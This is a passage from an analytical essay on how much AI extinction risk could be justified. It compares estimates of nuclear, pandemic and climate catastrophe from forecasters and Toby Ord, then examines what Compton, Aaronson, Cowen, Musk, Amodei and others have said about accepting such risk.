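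Even if people are willing to pay this much, the spending might not work. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations that varied the extinction risk between 0 and 2%, along with the share of the risk that spending could remove, how effective the spending is, the value of life, and the time before the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, even though the planner placed no value on future generations. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest, where the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. When the risk ranged up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

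These figures are not acceptable-risk thresholds, because a planner might accept a 10% AI risk when the alternative was worse and still want to spend a fifth of the economy on reducing it. When unable to stop AI, Growiec and Prettner's planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even with log utility and with AI bringing 30% growth.

Danger from sources other than AI can raise the level of AI risk people accept, but it lowers the value of spending on AI safety. In Jones's spending model, AI arrives regardless, and the benefit of making it safer is the years of life left to the people it would otherwise have killed. If a nuclear war would probably kill those people soon afterward, the same reduction in AI risk saves fewer years of life and is worth less money.

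## Estimates of nuclear, pandemic and climate catastrophe without advanced AI

Ruth and Omar assumed their figures for the danger of a world without advanced AI, which were 1% and 30% a century. Several people and groups have tried to estimate this danger, and most of their figures for an existential catastrophe from something other than AI lie between about 0.5% and 9% over the next century or so. Ruth's figure is near the bottom of that range, and Omar's is far above it. Omar's is closer to estimates for a lesser disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

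### Where the estimates come from

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the following hundred years. Ord reached his figures by personal judgment, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

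Only natural hazards have a long enough record to test such a figure. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes, cites a calculation based on how long humans and their closest ancestors have survived, which found that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. That limit is about 1 in 8,700 over a century, close to Ord's 1 in 10,000. The record is a weaker guide to the risk for modern civilization, which depends on fragile systems that early humans didn't have.

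In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds. For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

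The table sets their median forecasts for 2100 beside Ord's figures. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the figures for engineered pathogens from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Experts: catastrophe |
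|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.1% | 12% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Ord's estimates should be somewhat higher than the others, because they cover the period to 2120 and include outcomes such as a permanent collapse of civilization. These differences cannot explain why his estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

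Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the institute rewarded forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower risk estimates. They may have had better judgment in general, but superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

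The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that individuals in both groups did no better than if they had predicted no change. Accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. This is a reason to distrust their low estimate of AI risk, but it has little bearing on their estimate for nuclear war.

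The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes existential risk very seriously. About half the experts also dropped out. Small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute surveyed the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions.

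The most recent figures come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 its mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%. AI contributed about three percentage points of that, leaving about two for all other causes. Metaculus users compete for points, and those who wrongly predict survival lose none, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that this probably makes the forecasts too optimistic.

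A few extreme answers can also make a mean misleadingly high. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked Metaculus users how likely a global climate disaster, if one occurred, would be to reduce the population by at least 95%. The median answer was 1% and the mean was 6.6%.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay by someone who gave up looking for a trustworthy forecast, finds that Metaculus forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. Forecasts on one question put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.3%. Those on another series of questions implied a 3.7% or 12% chance of a 95% fall in population, depending on how the answers were combined. The different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive.

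### Nuclear war

Estimates of the probability of a nuclear disaster depend heavily on the death toll used to define one. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. A catastrophe as the tournament defined it would kill at least 80 times as many people, and extinction would kill practically everyone.

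The next table converts the experts' answers into yearly risks. It also shows the level of AI risk that would be acceptable if each were the only background risk, using the timing model's formula *r*\* = λ/(λ + δ) and assuming that safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year.

| Outcome of nuclear weapon use | Experts' estimate | Risk per year | Acceptable AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
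| More than 10% of humanity dead | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% | 0.07% |

Someone who is rightly alarmed by the first row and uses it to justify a gamble that could kill everyone accepts over 30 times more AI risk than would be justified by the figure in the last row. The right figure for an existential catastrophe is higher than the one in the last row, because a war could also permanently end civilization without killing everyone. But superforecasters' forecast for extinction is only about one fiftieth of their forecast for catastrophe, and experts' is about one fifteenth.

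Most of the deaths that a large nuclear war could cause would be from hunger. In a *nuclear winter*, smoke from burning cities and industry rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so harvests fail far from the fighting. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts two modeling studies. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects.

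The institute's forecasters disagreed about these nuclear winter models more than about almost anything else in the nuclear questions. Some thought even a regional war could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team said that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether the campaigning had influenced the models or the models had led people to campaign.

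Even the higher estimate leaves some 3 billion survivors. The forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Ord says in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* that no known scientific pathway leads from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, and that nobody has a solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilization. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

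The chance that a nuclear war starts is hard to estimate from history. Under the rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly probability below 3/*n*. When the tournament took place, nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, so the upper limit was about 4% a year. Some forecasters instead counted the near misses of the Cold War and guessed how likely each was to have ended in war. They had to decide what counts as a near miss, and governments may have kept some secret.

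The risk of nuclear war also depends on how leaders treat small probabilities. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles removed, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted whatever made nuclear war least likely, even if it was less effective. An average over past decades cannot predict which group a future president will listen to.

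Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen since his book. He cites the war in Ukraine and New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. He also notes that the MacArthur Foundation, which supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, has left the field. He expects arsenals to grow. The tournament's superforecasters expected only modest growth, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to about 13,500 in 2040, compared with a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. If today's arsenals could not cause extinction, growth on that scale probably would not change that.

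Public warnings can sound much worse than these figures. In *Doomsday Clock*, Shapira (2026) interviews Daniel Holz, who took part in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' decision to set its clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting reflects a combined judgment about nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies, and there is no scale for converting it into a yearly probability.

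### Pandemics

The superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from natural pathogens by 2100 at 0.0018%, and the experts put it at 0.01%. To end humanity, a natural disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth and kill almost all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen. Even so, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and by one estimate epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

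The most important disagreement about the baseline is over engineered diseases. Ord considers them about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear weapons are about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. If Ord is right, an AI meant to protect humanity needs to stop a small group with a laboratory, whereas if the superforecasters are right, it mostly needs to restrain governments.

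Those who fear engineered diseases argue that biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and easier, so more people can use it, including the rare few who want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to kill nearly all of humanity, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents. A future group might release a disease that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research on *mirror bacteria*, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. They warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize such bacteria.

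By contrast, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2017 analysis by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that called extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, though not impossible. He thinks the most plausible route to extinction may be several pathogens, or a pathogen combined with some other disaster. None of this evidence is enough to choose between estimates of 0.01% and 3.3%, and that choice affects the baseline more than any dispute about nuclear war.

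Ord says the evidence since 2020 is mixed. International solidarity over Covid-19 lasted only a few months, and the British and American governments spent disappointingly little afterward on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists developed several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown virus in wastewater before people fall ill. Another hope is cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These defenses work against new diseases as well as old ones, and they don't require superintelligence. If governments installed them widely, pandemic risk, the largest identified part of Ord's baseline, would shrink.

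### Climate change

Ord now puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe below the 1 in 1,000 he gave in his book. Climate change can still kill a very large number of people. In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh expects greater warming to worsen droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines and disease, with major effects on mortality worldwide.

The danger from climate change depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. Emissions look less alarming than they did. Many of the most severe predictions assumed the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, and Ord says the world is now heading somewhere between the lowest two.

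*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles from its level before industrialization. For decades its likely range, meaning the range with a two-thirds chance of being right, was 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a one-in-six chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at about 5%. Extreme warming therefore looks less likely, though typical outcomes have not become much milder. This matters for Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change because that risk came mostly from the extremes.

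The damage is the least certain part. In one model, certain low clouds break up if carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the preindustrial level, adding another 8°C of warming. The lower emissions pathways stay far below that concentration, and the modelers stress their uncertainty. Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases, and that climate change could make other threats worse. This indirect effect might be larger than the direct one. Hunger and instability could make nuclear war more likely, in which case some of the risk that forecasters assign to nuclear weapons is a consequence of climate change.

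Technology may also help less than people expect. The tournament's experts predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Even so, climate risk adds very little to the case for building superintelligence despite its risk. If safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, removing Ord's entire climate risk would lower his acceptable AI risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

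### How much AI risk these baselines justify

If there is a 2% chance that something other than AI ends humanity between 2026 and 2100, the background risk is about 0.027% a year. With an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 0.00027/0.10027, or about 0.3%. Combining Ord's separate figures for everything except AI gives about 8.7% over a century, or 0.091% a year, and a threshold of about 0.9%. (Subtracting his figure for AI from his rounded total gives 6.7%, and a threshold of 0.7%.)

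| Estimate | Risk from causes other than AI | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 3% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Metaculus | 2% by 2100 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Experts | 3% by 2100 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Ord | 8.7% in 100 years | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Each figure in the tournament rows is the median for all causes minus the median for AI. This is only a rough guide to the risk from other causes, because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for all causes.

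None of these baselines justifies launching at a 10% AI risk if humanity can wait and all that matters is its survival. Ord's comes close to justifying it when safety research is very slow. If the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait about 24 years on Ord's figures, 36 on Metaculus's and 48 on the superforecasters'. A larger baseline would shorten the wait. Omar could cite the Metaculus question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), to which users gave a 35% chance in August 2025. But that figure includes disasters caused by AI, and humanity could recover from most of the others.

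More than half of Ord's 8.7% comes from dangers he could not specify. McAleese lists them as 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for other risks from human activity. The essay criticizing unreliable forecasts ends with its author's own rough guesses, which also attribute more than half of the non-AI risk to unknown dangers (3% out of about 5%). Omar can reasonably say that nobody in 1900 would have listed nuclear weapons, but he also has to assume that superintelligence would remove dangers nobody can describe, when it might create some of them.

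It also matters that the baseline and the AI risk come from the same source. Tournament participants who gave higher risks for AI usually gave higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease too. Someone who combines the pessimists' high baseline with the optimists' low AI risk therefore holds a view that few forecasters share.

Applied to the Metaculus estimates of 3% for AI and 2% for everything else, the simple rule favors not building AI, as it does with Ord's estimates. Applied to the superforecasters' estimates of 0.38% for AI and about 0.6% for the rest, it seems to favor building, but their AI estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI by 2100. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AI that can fully replace human labor arrives by 2070. The same people had given 0.225% without that condition.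 The 1% estimate is the relevant one for deciding whether to build AI, and it exceeds 0.6%.

### A world that stops short of superintelligence

Forecasts for 2100 reflect what people expect to happen, and many forecasters expect powerful AI soon. In April 2026, according to Growiec and Prettner, the median Metaculus forecast for transformative AI was 2032. If forecasters thought that AI would either kill everyone or end all other dangers when it arrived, their 2% risk from other causes would all have to come in the about six years before then. That makes the risk 0.34% a year and raises the acceptable AI risk from 0.3% to 3.3%, which is almost exactly Omar's threshold.

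This is an extreme reading, because forecasters surely allow for later dates and for dangers that continue after AI arrives. But a forecast that includes a good chance of AI preventing catastrophe will understate the danger of a world that never builds it. A forecast can also overstate that danger, because forecasters may count deaths from an AI-designed plague under biology, although those deaths would not occur in a world without AI.

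An agreement to stop before superintelligence would still leave people with the AI they already have, which a good deal of recent work suggests could make biological attacks more likely. In 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over a decade, the chance of such an epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

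*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attackers who work alone and reaches a similar result. It assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1% a year, which adds 12,000 expected deaths annually. These figures imply that the average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people. Such an epidemic would be terrible, but 12,000 expected deaths are very few compared with the 62 million people who die each year anyway, so they make almost no difference to Bostrom's calculations for existing people.

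Both estimates depend on whether a machine's advice is enough for someone to do the laboratory work. Biologists disagree about how much of that work relies on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomized trial of how much language models help people in the laboratory. Its forecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028.

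The impersonal argument depends on whether AI makes extinction more likely, and an epidemic that kills everyone is far more extreme than one that kills 100,000 people. But if existing AI multiplied the tournament experts' estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens by five, as it did for smaller epidemics in the 2025 study, their total extinction risk by 2100 from causes other than superintelligence would rise from 3% to almost 7%. The acceptable AI risk would then rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. If the superforecasters are right that engineered pathogens carry only a 0.01% risk of extinction, multiplying that risk by five would make almost no difference.

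The experts' case awkwardly implies that the more danger developers add with their present models, the more risk the formula lets them take with the next one. Ruth could answer that developers should first remove that danger, for example by keeping their models from helping with pathogens. If they can, the extra risk is not part of the baseline. The danger is harder to remove from models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

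Existing AI could also affect nuclear risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists AI's contribution to military escalation among the main routes to a global catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner note that armed forces already use AI to identify targets, and think the pressure to let machines make decisions may be strongest in war. A treaty that banned superintelligence but not military AI would not remove this danger from the baseline risk.

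AI short of superintelligence may also make the world safer. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and Google DeepMind has since used AlphaFold to publish 200 million. Ord doesn't think this directly changes existential risk, and he worries that faster biology leaves less time to respond to new dangers. But the same knowledge can help vaccine designers, and some of the tournament's forecasters argued that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. If present systems can speed up defenses against disease, the baseline becomes safer during a pause, and humanity can wait longer for superintelligence.

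## What people who accept the risk have said

Several prominent people have said they would accept a considerable risk from AI, or have kept building AI after estimating such a risk. They rarely calculate a limit. Most name an alternative they consider bad and leave the listener to work out how much risk it justifies. Physicists faced a similar choice in 1942, and one of them reportedly set a numerical limit.

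### A limit of three in a million

In 1942, about eight physicists were discussing nuclear weapons in Berkeley, California, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The heat could force nitrogen nuclei together, releasing energy that would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

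Compton's account became widely known in 1959 through a magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. In Buck's article, Compton says it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck adds that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

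There are good reasons to doubt the number. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as high. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations showing that the air could not ignite.

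Those calculations did not produce a probability. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues that compared the energy burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater. The ratio between the two, which Teller and his colleagues called a safety factor, measures how far the air is from igniting if the physics is right. To estimate the chance of disaster, someone would also have had to guess how likely the physics was to be wrong.

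The physicists did not rule that out entirely. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the 1946 report ends with a call for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller wrote in 1945 that the first atomic test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts at the time of the test.

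If Buck's number is roughly right, Compton set a very strict limit of about three in a million, even though the alternative he considered was Nazi rule. A 10% risk from AI is more than 30,000 times as high, and few people would say that a world without advanced AI is as bad as one ruled by the Nazis. Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* describes Compton as ultimately responsible for building the bomb, so he also had a strong interest in letting the project continue.

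The simple rule would have allowed him a much higher risk if he had regarded Nazi rule as permanent, and therefore as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the bomb reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. A limit of three in a million then implies that extinction was about 33,000 times as bad as that victory. This is reasonable if people could survive Nazi rule and eventually overthrow it, but not if it would never end.

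Compton also had less reason to gamble than someone who hopes that AI will cure aging, because the bomb would not extend anyone's life. Physicists could hope to resolve the worry with a few months of calculation while the project continued. In the timing model, the acceptable risk is very low when safety progresses this quickly. Researchers have no comparable calculation that could show that superintelligence is safe.

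After the war, the baseline no longer included a Nazi victory. Before an underwater nuclear test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that the explosion might ignite the sea. He thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" was exceedingly weak. Wellerstein explains that Bridgman mainly feared the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless. The public had no say in the wartime decision. According to a reader of Wellerstein's blog, the former defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg found no historical evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with US civilian authorities.

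### Accepting risk for knowledge

In his post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) gave "curiosity and wonder" as a central reason for wanting AI systems like GPT to exist. He also introduced his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said it might be as high as 2%. Jones's models of growth and extinction risk produce a similar number for an imaginary planner whose reward is wealth and longer life.

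Aaronson's 2% is a threshold for acceptable risk, but someone could accept that risk for the sake of knowledge even if they believed the world without AI was perfectly safe. Some readers mistook the number for his estimate of the risk from AI, so he gave an actual estimate a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and about the same chance, or perhaps a higher one, that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

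This second argument does require a baseline. Aaronson wrote that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at "way higher than 2%", because of dangers such as nuclear war, runaway climate change and ecosystem collapse. If the danger without AI is 10%, for example, AI only has to remove a fifth of it to offset a 2% risk of its own. But his two estimates for AI are so close that they only weakly support going ahead, and he favored proceeding "with extreme caution".

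He may also have been comparing different outcomes. His 2% for AI refers to extinction, but his catastrophes include some that people survive, since he imagined survivors of the end of civilization arguing about how far AI was to blame. The comparison may therefore make the AI risk look more acceptable than it is.

When Aaronson wrote both posts, he was working at OpenAI on ways to make its products safer, and he told his readers so. He also said his calm was partly emotional. Fearing a being because it is more intelligent reminded him of school bullies and regimes that persecuted intellectuals, and he had spent his life opposing such people. That explains his attitude to AI better than it justifies accepting a particular level of risk.

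### Expecting AI to reduce the total danger

The economist Tyler Cowen appeals more directly to the risks of a world without AI. In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by the Bangkok Post, he wrote that "our default path, without AI, is hardly comforting" and argued that AI is more likely to lower existential risk than to raise it. He reasoned that humanity already faces many such risks, that limiting them requires better science, and that AI can improve science.

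Cowen gave no probability for either path and said nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. He cited supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war as existing dangers. He admitted these might not kill everyone, but thought they could do decisive damage to civilization. On Ord's estimates, their combined risk is only about 0.1% per century, so they could not justify a large risk from AI.

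Cowen does not think that risk is large, however. In his column, he calls AI no more dangerous than the other threats on his list, and takes calm financial markets as a sign that investors do not expect doom. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he was never convinced that AI would destroy the world. He and the pessimists therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. He doesn't say in the column whether he would still want to build it if the risk were 10%.

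Another of Cowen's essays, *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, republished by The Free Press in 2023, offers a more general reason to distrust the baseline. He observes that most living Americans have known only physical safety, American dominance and a lack of radical technological change, which he describes as a bubble "outside of history". If he is right, Ruth may be relying too much on recent experience when she expects a calm century without AI. But a return to normal history would mean more wars and upheavals of the kind humanity has so far always survived.

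A reader commenting on Haggstrom's critique of Bostrom's paper on superintelligence wrote that they would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk of extinction and seriously consider 20%. They mainly wanted to cure people who are alive now, but they also saw a very high risk that, without superintelligence, humanity would die out within 1,000 years or end up in a dictatorship.

If "very high" means 90%, the background risk is about 0.23% a year. Under the timing model, the threshold is then a little over 2% if safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, and almost 19% if the cut is only 1% a year. The reader's 1% is easy to defend on grounds of survival alone, but defending 20% requires assuming very slow safety research or giving a large extra weight to curing people soon. The reader agreed that an operation should normally wait until it is safe. Haggstrom replied that the public should at least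 be asked for permission, and that a risk as low as 1%, or even 20%, was wishful thinking under anything like present conditions.

### Stagnation, falling population and missed climate goals

Other advocates are concerned about a slower decline. The investor Peter Thiel has argued for years that progress outside computing has been disappointing since about 1970. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said people should try AI because the alternative was stagnation. He also worried that fear of disasters would lead people to accept a world government that suppresses technology. Thiel has invested in AI companies, so he stands to gain if others agree with him.

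He did not say how large a risk of catastrophe he would accept to escape stagnation, and he compared AI's likely impact with that of the internet. An AI with that much impact might make the economy grow somewhat faster, but it would not end war or aging, so it could not justify the kind of risk people attribute to superintelligence.

Birth rates are falling in most of the world, so the economist Robin Hanson expects the population to peak and then shrink. He argues that innovation will nearly stop as the population and the economy shrink, and that it may not recover until small groups with many children, such as the Amish, have grown large enough to replace today's societies. AI could prevent this by doing the work that a larger population would have done. Hanson also worries that the world's cultures are merging into one, which leaves less competition to weed out harmful customs.

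This decline would be serious but slow. Suppose women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, and a generation lasted 30 years. Once the age structure had adjusted, a population of eight billion would shrink to about 2.6 billion after a century and 280 million after three. Humanity could still wait the 46 years that Ruth wants before launching superintelligence. But AI research might stop before anyone finished it, in which case the acceptable delay is decades rather than centuries. Birth rates might also rise without AI if families or governments changed their behavior.

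Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, made a similar argument about climate change at a conference on AI and energy in Washington in October 2024. He said that the world would not meet its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. The risk he accepted was higher emissions from AI's power use, not human extinction.

Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, even after a target has been missed, so Schmidt's bet is good only if AI eventually prevents more emissions than it causes. Since climate change accounts for very little of the estimated risk of existential catastrophe, his argument would not justify accepting a 10% chance that AI kills everyone.

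### Developers who state double-digit risks

People who build AI have named much higher risks than Aaronson or Cowen did. The figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published in September 2026, and from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Person | Position | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | Over 10% within ten years | Human extinction |
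| Dario Amodei | Heads Anthropic | 10 to 25% | Something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization |
| Elon Musk | Founded xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
| Shane Legg | Co-founded Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |

Hubinger was responding to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger supported the warning and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios observes that people within an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear a risk they would never accept from an airplane.

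None of these statements includes a figure for the danger of a world without AI. Over the ten years that Hubinger's estimate covers, Omar's baseline would add up to about 3.5% and Ord's to about 0.9%. To justify a 10% risk by comparison with other catastrophes, a developer would have to count dangers many decades away and explain why a safer launch could not happen before then.

Amodei has said more about the benefits. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. If so, the main harm from doing without AI is ordinary illness and death. In Bostrom's and Jones's models, that harm can justify accepting a double-digit percentage risk of extinction. But Amodei's risk estimate also covers disasters short of extinction.

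A developer's p(doom) is also not a limit on how much risk to accept. If Amodei believed that closing his company would remove a 25% risk, keeping it open would show that he accepts that risk. Keeping it open shows much less if he believes that his competitors would create the same risk without him.

### If someone else will build it anyway

Many people who call the world without AI dangerous also say that nobody can prevent AI. Cowen does both in his column. Instead of asking for a p(doom), he suggests asking, "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" His argument about the default path concerns a world without AI, but this question assumes there will be no such world.

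Musk relies mainly on inevitability, and the reasons he gave in June 2025 do not depend on the threat of nuclear war, disease or stagnation in a world without advanced AI. He said that he had been slow to work on AI because he did not want to make the *Terminator* films come true, but had realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather participate than watch, and that he would like to be alive to see the result even if it was bad.

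For someone in Musk's position, the baseline is a world in which other companies build the AI. Suppose a developer thinks its competitors' systems carry a 25% risk of catastrophe and its own would carry 20%. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, joining the race reduces the total risk from 25% to about 23.3%. The developer can think this worthwhile and still believe it would be far better if nobody built AI.

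Joining can also make the race worse. If the extra competition leads every company to cut corners and raises the risk of each system by two percentage points, the total risk becomes 25.3%, slightly higher than if the developer had stayed out. Developers can easily overlook this effect because they see their own safety work more clearly than the pressure they put on others.

The best way to separate the two reasons is to ask what people would want if governments could enforce a worldwide ban. Someone who builds AI only because others will should welcome the ban. Omar thinks humanity needs superintelligence to escape other dangers, so he should oppose a permanent ban, although he would accept a temporary halt.

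*Making Sense of the Death Race* applies a similar test to engineers who say that China will build superintelligence if they don't, reasoning that people who expected disaster either way would at least bring up an international treaty. The supplement adds that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason when they started the company, and that it does not match China's public position by mid-2025. This is evidence that competition with China was not the original motive, but it could have become a real constraint since then.

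### AI as humanity's heir

A few people doubt that human extinction would be so bad if AI replaced us. *Making Sense of the Death Race* repeats an account of an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital forms of life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, has asked whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

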